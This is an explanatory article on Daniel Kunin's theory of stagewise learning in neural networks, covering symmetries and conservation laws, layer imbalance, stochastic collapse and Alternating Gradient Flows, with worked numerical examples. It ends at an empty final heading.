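# Daniel Kunin's theory of how neural networks learn in stages

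## Training dynamics, symmetry and conserved quantities

A training algorithm adjusts a neural network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that turn an input into an output, to lower the loss. The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. It often falls unevenly. It can stay almost flat for a long stretch of training, drop quickly, and then go flat again. Why does this happen, and can a theory predict when the next drop will come?

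Daniel Kunin, a deep learning theorist, has worked on this question with co-authors since about 2020. He took his doctorate at Stanford under Surya Ganguli before becoming a postdoctoral researcher at UC Berkeley. In *learning mechanics*, an interview with Imbue, an AI company that supports some of this research, he describes learning as the movement of a model through the space of its possible weights, and physicists have spent centuries building tools to describe movement.

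The work began with *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) and *Noether's Learning Dynamics* (Tanaka and Kunin, 2021), which looked for quantities that training keeps fixed. Kunin and others then studied regions of weight space that training cannot leave, in *Stochastic Collapse* (2023), and the balance between a network's layers, in *Get Rich Quick* (2024). *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) predicted the drops in loss. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argued that a general theory of training is emerging.

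### Plateaus and saddle points

The loss is like height in a landscape where every point is one setting of all the weights. Gradient flow idealises training as continuous motion straight downhill, at a speed proportional to the steepness of the slope. The motion has no momentum, so it becomes very slow wherever the ground levels out. Real training mostly uses some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves in discrete steps whose size depends on the learning rate. SGD estimates each slope from a small random batch of the data, which makes the steps noisy.

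A drop of syrup flowing down from a ridge in the loss landscape nearly stops when it reaches a mountain pass. A valley lies ahead, but the ground near the pass slopes so gently that the drop takes a long time to get going again. The pass is a saddle point, where the slope is zero but some direction still leads downhill. On a graph of the loss, the wait near the saddle appears as a plateau, where the loss hardly changes, and the descent appears as a sudden fall. A training run that passes several saddles in turn traces what Kunin, in *Gradients and Groups*, calls a staircase. If the network acquires a distinct piece of structure at each fall, this is stagewise learning.

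Even simple networks can learn in stages. In 2014 Ganguli, Andrew Saxe and James McClelland described long plateaus and rapid transitions in networks whose output is a linear function of the input.

Learning in stages outwardly resembles two better-known phenomena, grokking and emergent abilities, but the resemblance alone does not show that they share a cause. In grokking, a network's accuracy on test data jumps long after the network has fitted its training data. Emergent abilities appear abruptly as training or model size increases.

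### A network with two weights

A symmetry here is any change to a network's weights that leaves its output the same on every input. The smallest network that shows what symmetry does to training has two weights in a row, f(x) = a·w·x. Doubling a and halving w is a symmetry of this network, and it is continuous because any positive factor works in place of two. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) also lists discrete symmetries, such as swapping two hidden units along with their connections. The argument that follows requires a continuous symmetry.

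Train the network on one example, with input x and correct answer y, using the loss ½(y − a·w·x)². Write r for the remaining error, y − a·w·x. Gradient flow then gives

da/dt = r·x·w and dw/dt = r·x·a,

and therefore

d(a² − w²)/dt = 2a(r·x·w) − 2w(r·x·a) = 0.

Under gradient flow, the weights a and w each change at a rate proportional to the other, with the same factor r·x. Their squares therefore change at the same rate, so the difference a² − w² is a conserved quantity that keeps its starting value throughout training. More training examples change only the common factor, so the result holds for any dataset.

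For example, suppose the network starts at a = 3 and w = 0 and is trained to return 20 when x is 1. The conserved quantity is 3² − 0² = 9. Infinitely many pairs of weights multiply to 20 and fit the data equally well, such as 10 and 2 or 20 and 1, but the starting point determines which pair gradient flow can reach. Here it can end only at a = 5 and w = 4, because 5² − 4² = 9 and no other pair of positive numbers with product 20 satisfies the conservation law.

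Kunin (2025), in *An Introduction to the Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, uses nearly the same network, with w as a list of weights, as his minimal model of learning. He writes the conserved difference as δ. It is the imbalance between the two layers, and in later work it becomes a control on when a network starts to learn features. (If the layers have different learning rates, each squared term has to be multiplied by the other layer's rate.)

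### Three symmetries of real networks

In a 2021 ICLR paper, Kunin and colleagues extended this argument to networks of practical size. At every point in weight space, a continuous symmetry gives a direction in which the loss does not change. The gradient is perpendicular to that direction, so gradient flow, which moves only along the gradient, never moves along the symmetry. They proved that, under a technical condition on how the symmetry acts, the inner product of the weights with the symmetry direction is conserved. The result resembles Emmy Noether's theorem of 1918, which links each continuous symmetry of a physical system to a conservation law.

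They worked out three families of symmetry. Translation symmetry comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's final scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score does not change the probabilities, so gradient flow preserves the sum of the corresponding weights. Scale symmetry comes from batch normalisation, a layer that standardises the signal reaching each unit. Multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights by a positive constant does not change the layer's output, so gradient flow preserves the squared length of those weights. Rescale symmetry extends the two-weight example to every hidden ReLU unit. A ReLU passes positive signals unchanged and blocks negative ones, so multiplying its incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the network's output unchanged.

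Real training runs don't obey these laws exactly. In the earlier example, where a = 3 and w = 0, one discrete step with a learning rate of 0.01 moves w to 0.6 and leaves a unchanged, so a² − w² falls from 9 to 8.64. This happens because the step is straight, while the path that conserves a² − w² is curved. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the drop per step is 0.0036, a hundredth as much. Covering the same distance then takes about ten times as many steps, so the total drift is roughly proportional to the learning rate. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, also pulls a² − w² steadily towards zero.

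Kunin and colleagues derived equations for both effects. In the table, η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay, and G is the squared length of the gradient for the relevant weights.

| Symmetry | Architectural feature | Conserved by gradient flow | Change with finite steps and weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Softmax | Sum of the weights, S | dS/dt = −λS |
| Scale | Batch normalisation | Squared length of the weights, N | dN/dt = −2λN + ηG |
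| Rescale | ReLU and similar units | Squared outgoing minus squared incoming weights, δ | dδ/dt = −2λδ + η(G_out − G_in) |

In the scale equation, each gradient step lengthens the weights because it is perpendicular to them, while weight decay shortens them. Once the two effects balance, the weights keep their length and only turn, at an angular speed of √(2λ/η) radians per unit of time, where each step lasts η. With a learning rate η of 0.1 and weight decay λ of 0.0001, that is about a quarter of a degree per step.

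Momentum, which replaces the current gradient with a running average of past ones, gives the weights inertia. The sum of the softmax weights then follows the equation of a damped spring. At ordinary settings, the damping is strong enough that the sum decays without oscillating. With learning rate η, weight decay λ and momentum coefficient β, the sum oscillates when (1 − β)² is smaller than 2ηλ(1 + β). For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.005, this condition predicts oscillation at β = 0.99 but not at β = 0.9, and Kunin and colleagues observed both results.

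### How well the predictions matched

Kunin and colleagues tested the theory on VGG-16, an image-recognition network with about 18 million weights. They trained it for 100 passes through Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small pictures in 200 classes. The theory covers 12,751 combinations of weights in the version with batch normalisation: 8,323 from rescale symmetry, 4,227 from scale symmetry and 201 from translation symmetry. Individual weights moved erratically, but these combinations traced smooth curves that almost exactly matched the predictions.

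Only the translation curve could be predicted before training, because the starting weights and the training settings determine it. The scale and rescale curves also depend on the size of the gradients, which the researchers measured during the same run with optimisers modified to keep a running total. An appendix to the paper derives almost identical laws by direct algebra from the SGD update without momentum, so a close match was to be expected. The experiment does show that the continuous equations describe discrete training well at realistic settings.

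Kunin and colleagues point out that every random batch has the same symmetries as the full dataset, so batch noise never pushes the weights along a symmetry direction. This is correct for infinitesimal steps, but they note that noise and finite steps can interact. The interaction matters in the two-weight network, where one step on a single example multiplies a² − w² by exactly 1 − η²r²x². If the data contain errors that no choice of weights can remove, the error r keeps returning to nonzero values, the factor keeps falling below one, and the imbalance shrinks toward zero. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) reports that, in the same model, gradient descent on the full data preserves the difference while SGD drives it to zero.

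Tanaka and Kunin restated the theory in terms of mechanics, with the loss as potential energy and the learning rule as kinetic energy. The loss has a scale symmetry that the learning rule lacks. They showed that this mismatch makes a network with normalisation layers behave as if it had an adaptive optimiser that, like RMSProp, takes smaller steps after large gradients. When they held the lengths of the weights fixed in VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, accuracy hardly changed at a learning rate of 0.001 but fell at 0.03, consistent with the prediction that the effect requires large steps.

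### What the conserved quantities leave open

Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) show in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* that every conservation law has a corresponding symmetry, at least locally, but that some symmetries have no corresponding conserved quantity. This contradicts the Stanford AI Lab account, which states that every symmetry of an architecture has one. Their example is a linear network with two layers of four weights each, which has four independent continuous symmetries but only three independent conserved quantities. The remaining symmetry is a rotation, for which the formula in *Neural Mechanics* gives zero whatever the weights are, so it doesn't constrain them.

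Nguyen and Montúfar find that when there is a gap between symmetries and conservation laws, the conserved values at the start cannot determine which minimum training will reach, though they can still determine some of its properties. In the two-weight network, by contrast, the conserved value and the data together fixed the endpoint. They also tracked the conserved quantities of attention, the component a language model uses to relate words to one another, through a long SGD run. The laws held approximately while the model learned, but for some blocks of weights they became less accurate as training went on.

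Rotational symmetry affects training when the optimiser has momentum. In *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) studied an optimiser that behaves like a frictionless physical system with fixed total energy. Rotational symmetry in attention makes this system conserve angular momentum, and the energy used in rotation is not available for lowering the loss. They broke the symmetry by adding untrained offsets to the attention layers, and the optimiser became competitive on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with SOAP, a method that needs more memory.

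A conserved quantity restricts the path the weights can take, but it does little to determine how long a plateau lasts. Suppose the two-weight network is trained to return 1 when x is 1, once from a = w = 0.1 and once from a = w = 0.001. In both runs a² − w² stays at zero, and the loss starts just under 0.5, close to the saddle at a = w = 0. Under gradient flow, the first run gets halfway to the correct output after 2.3 units of time. The second takes 6.9 because it starts closer to the saddle.

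The conservation laws in *Neural Mechanics* also cannot determine the order in which a network learns, because they hold for any dataset and that order depends on the data. A theory of stages therefore has to use the data to work out which saddles a training run will visit, as Kunin and colleagues later did for two-layer networks in *Alternating Gradient Flows*.

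## How layer imbalance and invariant sets delay learning

The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq considers the conserved quantities of neural networks mostly uninformative. They mainly distinguish between weight settings that compute the same function, so their values seem to carry little information about what the network has learned. In physics, by contrast, two clouds of gas with different energies behave differently. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), the mathematician similarly counts the rescaling of ReLU units among the "boring generic symmetries".

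Two networks that compute the same function can learn very differently with further training, so the objection holds only for a network that has finished training. Take the two-weight network f(x) = a·w·x, once with a = w = 1 and once with a = 10 and w = 0.1. Both return x, but a² − w² is 0 in the first and 99.99 in the second. Under gradient flow, the output at x = 1 changes at a rate of a² + w² times the remaining error, so the unbalanced network's output changes about 50 times as fast for the same error. Nearly all of that change comes from w, because the large a multiplies its gradient.

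Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, showed that this imbalance also affects whether a network changes its internal features, and when.

### Lazy and rich learning

In lazy learning, a network fits its data while its features stay nearly fixed, much as a linear model only adjusts the weights on a fixed set of features. In rich learning, the features change too. Theorists distinguish the two with the neural tangent kernel, a table with an entry for every pair of inputs. Each entry measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on the other. The table changes substantially in rich learning but hardly at all in lazy learning.

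Lénaïc Chizat and co-authors showed in 2019 that multiplying a network's output by a large enough factor makes its learning lazy. Kunin and colleagues found that the relative scale of the layers also matters, including which layer is larger.

Their minimal model is the two-weight network with w as a list of incoming weights to its one hidden neuron, f(x) = a·wᵀx. With learning rates η_a and η_w, the conserved imbalance is

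δ = η_w·a² − η_a·‖w‖².

The product β = a·w describes the function the network computes, and β* is the function that fits the data best. The alignment φ is the cosine of the angle between w and β*, so it is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they point the same way. The results below assume uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and the numerical examples set both learning rates and the length of β* to 1.

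**When δ is large and positive**, the outgoing weight a is large, so w changes quickly while a barely changes. The function β moves straight towards β*, as in ordinary linear regression, and the error shrinks roughly as e^(−δt). This counts as lazy learning even though w turns towards β*, because the kernel depends almost entirely on a², which stays nearly constant.

When δ is zero, both layers learn at similar speeds. From a very small start, w turns towards β* while the output is still close to zero, and then both layers grow together and the loss falls. The alignment φ follows dφ/dt = 1 − φ², so it rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in about 1.4 units of time. The kernel changes in both direction and size, so this is rich learning.

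**Large negative δ.** Now w is large and a is small, so a learns quickly while w hardly turns. The network soon reaches the best fit available in the direction that w already has. Any further progress requires w to turn, which happens at the rate

dφ/dt = η_a·η_w·‖β*‖²·φ(1 − φ²)/|δ|.

Integrating this equation gives the time that φ needs to rise from 0.1 to 0.9:

T = |δ|·[ln(0.9/√0.19) − ln(0.1/√0.99)] ≈ 3.02·|δ|.

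The wait is therefore about 30 units of time at |δ| = 10 and about 300 at |δ| = 100. The initial fit takes about 1/|δ| units, so a tenfold increase in |δ| makes the fit ten times faster and the wait ten times longer. Kunin and colleagues call this a delayed rich regime.

The delay resembles a plateau more than grokking, because the network has not yet fitted its training data. If φ is 0.1 after the initial fit, the training loss has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.495. The network remains near a saddle point, where a is zero and w is perpendicular to β*.

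A large negative δ does not delay learning in every linear network. Kunin and colleagues found that when the hidden layer is at least as wide as both the input and the output, a large imbalance of either sign leads to lazy learning. One layer can then fit the data alone, so the slow layer does not have to change. The delayed regime appears in narrower networks, where the fast layer cannot reach the solution alone. In these networks, negative δ causes the delay when there are fewer outputs than inputs, as in the one-neuron model, and positive δ causes it when there are more. *From Lazy to Rich* (Domine, Anguita and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that Kunin co-authored, derives further exact solutions for how initialisation affects learning in deep linear networks.

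### Why ReLU networks differ

In a two-layer ReLU network, each hidden neuron has its own δ. Unlike a linear neuron, it is active only for some inputs, and the direction of its incoming weights determines which ones. Rotating those weights therefore changes which inputs activate the neuron, which changes the kernel.

A positive δ makes a linear network lazy, but it can speed up rich learning in a ReLU network because it goes with small incoming weights that learn fast and turn easily. A sideways move of 0.01 turns a weight vector of length 0.01 by 45 degrees, but turns one of length 1 by only about half a degree. The network can therefore reorganise its neurons while its weights move only a short distance. With a large negative δ, the directions of the incoming weights stay almost fixed, and the network mostly adjusts how much each neuron contributes to the output.

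Kunin and colleagues tested this by training ReLU networks with 50 hidden neurons to imitate a network with three. The training set had 20 points in two dimensions. Starting from a small overall scale, the network with δ = 1 aligned its neurons closely with those of the three-neuron network, while the one with δ = −1 showed no alignment. In a larger version with 100 input dimensions and 1,000 examples, averaged over 16 random seeds, the lowest test loss also came from a small overall scale and a large positive δ. (The caption of that plot describes this combination as lazy, apparently by mistake, since the paper's text and its other results describe it as rich.)

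### What the grokking experiment shows

Kunin and colleagues also tried to change the timing of grokking in a single-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind modern language models. The task was modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 7 is 4.

They divided the initial embeddings by a factor α of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 or 10. The embeddings, the weights that turn each symbol and its position into a list of numbers, made up less than 6% of the network's parameters. Separately, they multiplied the network's output by a factor τ between 0.5 and 1.5 and divided the learning rate by τ². They trained the network with each of the 25 combinations of α and τ from five random starting points, for at most 30,000 steps, and counted the steps until accuracy on validation data reached 99%.

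Smaller embeddings significantly shortened the time to grokking, and the fastest runs combined them with settings that favour rich learning. Kunin and colleagues plot the step counts but do not report the split between training and validation data or summarise the speed-up as a single number.

In *Position*, a paper that argues for studying simple layered models first, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe this result as controlling grokking with layer imbalance. "Controlling" is accurate, because changing the initial scale of the embeddings changed when grokking happened. But the experiment does not establish that a lazy start causes the delay in an ordinary run. Kunin and colleagues measured accuracy in the transformer, but their evidence on how the kernel changes comes from other networks, and they list the extension to deeper nonlinear networks as the main limitation of their theory.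 Dividing the embeddings by α also reduces the total size of the weights, which could instead explain the speed-up.

Evidence for that rival explanation is mixed. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) presents evidence that the norm of the weights, or their overall size, controls when grokking happens, but does not claim that this is true everywhere. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the norm rose during grokking and concludes that grokking does not require a falling norm.

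Other evidence favours the lazy-start account. Nam and colleagues review work by Tanishq Kumar and co-authors, who removed the delay in a small image classifier and a one-layer transformer by scaling down the network's output, which moves it out of the lazy regime. But *Let Me Grok for You* (2025) reports that grokking persisted after careful tuning of the initial scale, and *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reports grokking without a large initial scale when training penalised measures of complexity other than that norm. A lazy start therefore looks like one of several routes to grokking.

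The embeddings may also cause some of the delay themselves. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (AlquBoj and AlQuabeh, 2025) found that simple networks without embeddings could generalise immediately on modular arithmetic, and that adding embeddings introduced the delay. The paper attributes part of the delay to rare symbols, whose embeddings receive few updates, which is unrelated to δ. It attributes the rest to saddle points created when later weights multiply the embeddings, an explanation much closer to Kunin's. In its experiments, giving the embeddings their own learning rate likewise sped up training.

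### Regions that training cannot leave

Layer imbalance delays learning even when training is without noise. In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) studied a delay caused by the noise in SGD.

They began with invariant sets, regions of weight space that SGD cannot leave, whatever the learning rate and whichever examples it draws. One kind corresponds to a network with a neuron removed. Suppose all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are zero, along with its bias, the constant added to its input. The gradient of the incoming weights is proportional to the outgoing weights, and the gradient of the outgoing weights is proportional to the neuron's activity. Both gradients are therefore zero, and the neuron stays switched off. This holds for any activation function that returns zero at zero, as most modern ones do.

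In another kind of invariant set, two neurons in the same layer have the same incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights. Every batch then gives them the same update, so they stay identical, and the network is equivalent to one with one fewer neuron. A network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons has 100 invariant sets in which a neuron is switched off and 4,950 in which two neurons are identical, one for each pair.

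Both kinds come from discrete symmetries. For example, the invariant set for swapping two neurons is the set of points that the swap leaves unchanged. The continuous symmetries behind δ restrict the path of the weights everywhere, while an invariant set traps only the training runs that enter it.

### How noise can hold training at a saddle

SGD will almost never start exactly inside one of these sets, so they matter only if something draws training towards them. Chen and colleagues showed that noise can do this, because the noise fades as the weights approach the set. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but one step of each kind leaves the weight at 75% of its former size, so over many steps it almost certainly shrinks towards zero.

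In one dimension, with the invariant set at zero, the set attracts training if

L''(0) + ½D''(0) > 0.

Here L'' is the curvature of the training loss and D measures the strength of the noise, which grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size. At a saddle point, L'' is negative along the downhill direction. Gradient flow would eventually escape in that direction, but strong enough noise makes the sum positive and keeps training at the saddle.

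Chen and colleagues illustrated this with a loss that has two valleys and a hilltop between them at zero, where the curvature is −1.5. The condition requires D'' to exceed 3. In simulations with D'' = 1, the runs spread around the valleys with some bias towards the hilltop. With D'' = 6.25, they collapsed onto the hilltop, where the loss between the valleys is highest. In higher dimensions, they proved only a sufficient condition, so a set that doesn't meet it might still attract training.

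The link to delayed learning is clearest in a two-layer linear network. Such a network learns its data as separate modes, each linking one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs, and the strength s of a mode measures how strongly they correlate. For learning rate η and noise amplitude ζ, a mode collapses to zero if

s < ηζ²/2.

With ζ = 2 and η = 0.1, the threshold is 0.2, so noise suppresses a mode of strength 0.1. Cutting the learning rate to 0.01 lowers the threshold to 0.02 and lets the mode grow. While the mode is small, its typical size changes as e^((2s − ηζ²)t), so it shrinks at a rate of 0.2 before the cut and grows at a rate of 0.16 afterwards.

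The mode takes time to reappear. Fifty units of time at the higher learning rate, or 500 steps, shrink it by a factor of about 22,000. It then needs about 62 units to regain its former size, which takes about 6,250 steps because each step now covers only a tenth as much time. This mode would not affect the loss curve for thousands of steps after the cut, and then its effect would appear quite suddenly.

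This can help a network generalise, because weak modes often reflect chance features of the training data. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, a linear network trained on noisy examples for 50,000 steps at a high learning rate and 10,000 at a lower one. Runs with more gradient noise ended with lower test loss.

The same noise also counteracts the delay in *Get rich quick*. In the linear model of Chen and colleagues, the imbalance between layers decays as e^(−ηζ²t), halving every 1.7 units of time at η = 0.1 and ζ = 2. If the one-neuron network lost its imbalance that fast, a δ of −10 would almost vanish long before the 30-unit wait ended. Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out such effects. It is less clear how quickly real networks become balanced. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a small image classifier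 was most balanced at a learning rate of 0.01 and less balanced at higher and lower rates.

### Evidence from image networks

Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in two image-recognition networks, VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. These datasets contain small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, respectively. The team replaced ReLU with GELU, a smoother activation function, because ReLU's extra symmetry could have made the invariant sets harder to identify.

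After training, many layers contained large clusters of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. To count the independent neurons, the team discarded neurons whose weights were below 10% of the largest in the layer and merged those that differed by less than 10% of their size. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons, as the theory predicts.

That comparison does not isolate the effect of noise, because all of the runs used weight decay, which also pulls weights towards zero more strongly per step at a higher learning rate. A separate experiment provides better evidence. The team kept the learning rate fixed and added noise by giving some training images random wrong labels, and the number of independent neurons also fell.

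They then tested whether a long period at a high learning rate helps because it simplifies the network. Training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. The team cut the rate to 0.01 after 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps and averaged eight runs for each. The later the cut, the fewer independent neurons the network had at that point and the higher its final accuracy. So the network was still changing after its loss and accuracy had levelled off. The experiment does not prove that having fewer independent neurons improved accuracy, since a longer run at a high learning rate changes other things too.

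Smaller batches make the gradient noisier, so in theory they should act like a higher learning rate and leave fewer independent neurons. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the number instead shifted irregularly from layer to layer. They suggest that the cause may be SGD drawing examples without replacement, or their random alterations to the training images. Until someone tests those explanations, the batch-size results count against a simple version of the theory, in which only the ratio of learning rate to batch size matters.

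Noise does not always stop a network from learning a mode. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) derived the noise from the data instead of assuming a fixed amplitude ζ. In their model, if the labels contain no errors, the noise along a mode disappears once the network has learned it, and SGD ends at the same solution as gradient flow. The continuous equations predicted timing poorly. In one comparison, SGD took about 200 units of time to learn every mode, while a simulation of the continuous equations took about 30. Noise typically slowed learning compared with ordinary gradient descent, but the network still learned its modes from strongest to weakest.

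## How a network moves from one plateau to the next

Theorists knew well before Kunin's work that linear networks learn their modes from strongest to weakest. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli derived the sequence in 2014 for networks whose starting weights already line up with the modes. In 2021, Arthur Jacot and co-authors conjectured that deep linear networks with very small starting weights move from one saddle point to the next. In 2023, Scott Pesme and Nicolas Flammarion worked out exactly which saddles a diagonal linear network visits and when it leaves each one. A diagonal linear network is the simplest case because each input has its own pair of weights.

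Each of these analyses covered one kind of network. In *Alternating Gradient Flows* (AGF), Kunin and colleagues gave a single procedure that computes the order, timing and size of the drops in loss for two-layer networks that start from small weights.

### Dormant and active neurons

The output of a two-layer network is the sum of the contributions of its hidden neurons. AGF divides these neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are so close to zero that they hardly affect the output, and active ones, whose weights are large enough to shape it. All neurons start out dormant.

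When the active neurons have reached their best possible fit and the dormant ones are exactly at zero, the slope of the loss is zero, so training can stall at that point. A network with 18 hidden neurons has 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways of splitting them into dormant and active, and each split can produce such a point, though training visits only a few of these points.

What ends the stall is the error that the active neurons leave behind. Write r(x) for this residual, the correct answer minus the output of the active neurons, and f_i(x) for the contribution of dormant neuron i. The neuron's utility is

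U_i = E⟨f_i(x), r(x)⟩,

the average over the data of the inner product between the two. It is high when the neuron's contribution points the same way as the remaining error. Dormant neurons barely change the output, so they leave the residual alone and do not affect one another. Each one climbs its own utility independently.

A neuron near zero can change direction long before it becomes large. Let κ be the power of the neuron's length with which its utility grows near zero. For a linear or ReLU neuron κ is 2, because its contribution multiplies incoming by outgoing weights. Kunin and colleagues show that the direction turns at a speed proportional to ‖θ_i‖^(κ−2), where θ_i stands for all of the neuron's weights, while the length grows as

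d‖θ_i‖/dt = κ·‖θ_i‖^(κ−1)·Ū_i.

Here Ū_i is the utility the neuron would have if its length were 1. When κ is 2, the turning speed does not depend on length. A neuron of length 0.001 has to move only about 0.001 to turn through a large angle, but it must double in length ten times to reach 1.

So the weights keep changing during a plateau. Martin, Bach and Biroli proved this for a class of linear networks in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026). The smaller the starting weights, the longer the loss takes to fall, but the directions of the weights still line up with the data in a fixed amount of time.

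AGF determines when a plateau ends by adding up κŪ_i over time for each dormant neuron. Kunin and colleagues call this total accumulated utility. When κ is 2, the logarithm of the neuron's length grows by exactly this amount, so the neuron reaches length 1 when the total reaches log(1/‖θ_i(0)‖). The first neuron to reach that length becomes active.

The two-weight network f(x) = a·w·x shows how accurate the estimate is. If both weights start at 0.001 and the correct output is 1, the neuron's initial length is 0.0014 and Ū is ½, so AGF predicts activation after 6.6 units of time. The output actually gets halfway to its correct value after 6.9 units. If both weights start at 0.1, the predicted time is 2.0 and the exact time is 2.3. AGF is early by about a third of a unit in both cases because it assumes that the residual stays constant until activation. The relative error therefore shrinks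 as the wait gets longer.

Once a neuron activates, all the active neurons move down the slope of the loss together until they settle. This takes almost no time compared with the plateau and appears as the sudden drop on the loss curve. The residual is now different, which changes the utility of every dormant neuron, and the next plateau begins.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

The accumulated totals carry over from one plateau to the next. One example is a diagonal linear network with two inputs of variance 1 and correlation 0.5, where the correct coefficients are 2 and 1. Time is measured in units of log(1/α), where α is the size of the starting weights. As α approaches 0, each input's total grows at a rate equal to the input's correlation with the residual, and the input activates when its total reaches 1.

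Initially, these rates are 2.5 and 2. The first input activates at time 0.4, and the loss falls from 3.5 to 0.375. The first input's coefficient jumps to 2.5, overshooting its correct value of 2 because it also compensates for the inactive second input. The second input's total has reached 0.8 at this point, but its rate drops to 0.75, so the remaining 0.2 takes another 0.27 units of time. The second input then activates at 0.67, the coefficients settle at 2 and 1, and the loss reaches zero. If the totals restarted at each drop, the second input would activate at 1.73 instead.

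For diagonal linear networks, Kunin and colleagues proved that AGF converges to Pesme and Flammarion's sequence of saddles and jump times as the starting weights vanish, and therefore to gradient flow. The proof uses a conserved quantity, the difference between the squares of an input's two weights. This difference stays at its tiny starting value, so a coefficient can change sign only by first shrinking almost to zero, which in AGF's terms means the active neuron goes dormant again.

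For fully connected linear networks, the same claim is a conjecture. The network should learn one mode at a time, and Kunin and colleagues give formulas for the loss and the time at each step. Their simulations closely match the formulas, including in a case where the input correlations do not line up with the modes. They have no general proof that AGF converges to gradient flow.

### A transformer that learns regression in steps

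AGF also covers a simplified transformer that has only attention and no softmax. Each prompt contains example inputs and their answers, which follow a linear rule, and the network must predict the answer for one more input. The rule differs from prompt to prompt. AGF recovers an earlier result by Yedi Zhang and co-authors, who showed that such a network learns one principal component at a time, starting with the direction in which the inputs vary most.

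Each attention head acts as a neuron, with κ equal to 3 because its output depends on the product of three sets of weights. The higher κ makes plateaus much longer. A neuron of length 0.001 must accumulate a total of 6.9 when κ is 2, but 999 when κ is 3.

A dormant head has the highest utility when it lines up with the strongest component that no active head has learned. If the inputs have variance λ along that component, the lower bound on the wait is proportional to 1/λ², so halving the variance quadruples the bound. For two components with variances 2 and 1 and nine examples per prompt, the formulas give a loss of 1.5 at the start, 0.72 after the first drop and 0.37 after the second. The loss never reaches zero because the network scales each component by a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the examples in the prompt.

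### Modular addition, one frequency at a time

The theory's most detailed application is to modular addition, the clock arithmetic used in the grokking experiments. Kunin and colleagues used a clock with p = 20 hours and a network with 18 hidden neurons that square their input. They encoded each number a by taking a template, which is a list of 20 values, and shifting it along by a places. Given the shifted templates for two numbers, the network must output the template shifted by their sum.

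The template consists of three waves, with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 and Fourier magnitudes 10, 5 and 2.5. Squaring lets a neuron multiply a wave from one input by a wave from the other. The product of two cosines contains the cosine of the sum of their angles, which is the term required for addition. The unwanted terms cancel across neurons whose waves have different phases. Six neurons are enough to learn one frequency exactly, so 18 are enough for three.

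Kunin and colleagues proved that a neuron's utility is highest when all its weights form waves at the strongest frequency the network has not yet learned. Learning a frequency of magnitude m lowers the loss by m²/p, and the wait before learning it has a lower bound proportional to 1/m³.

| Step | Frequency learned | Magnitude | Loss afterwards | Bound on the wait, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
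| Start | none | – | 6.56 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.56 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.31 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 64 |

In the last column, the size of the dormant neurons is fixed. In practice, these neurons keep growing during the earlier plateaus, which shortens the later waits. The analysis also assumes that all the neurons for a frequency activate together. When Kunin and colleagues ran AGF numerically from the same starting weights as gradient descent, the two agreed closely.

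AGF predicts the order in which frequencies appear as the network learns modular addition. This result does not explain grokking, the delay between fitting the training data and generalising, although modular addition is the standard task for studying it. The network trains on all 400 pairs of numbers, so there is no test set on which accuracy could lag behind.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied that delay on a 23-hour clock. They trained a network on 75% of the pairs with strong weight decay. The network first memorised the training pairs, while each neuron still mixed many frequencies. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies while the dominant one kept growing, and the test loss fell sharply. Kunin and colleagues present AGF without weight decay or held-out data.

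The predicted order also depends on the template. Most grokking experiments use one-hot inputs, which represent each number by a single 1 in a list of zeros. Every frequency then has the same magnitude, so magnitude alone does not predict an order.

With one-hot inputs, the data no longer rank the frequencies, so each neuron's starting weights determine which one it learns. Kunin and colleagues showed that, from small random weights, the frequencies inside each neuron grow independently at first. The one that starts with a large magnitude and well-matched phases in the incoming and outgoing weights comes to dominate, which they call a lottery ticket mechanism. The theory can therefore predict which frequency a given neuron will learn once its starting weights are known. In their network of 512 neurons, each neuron settled on one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11.

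### From clocks to other groups

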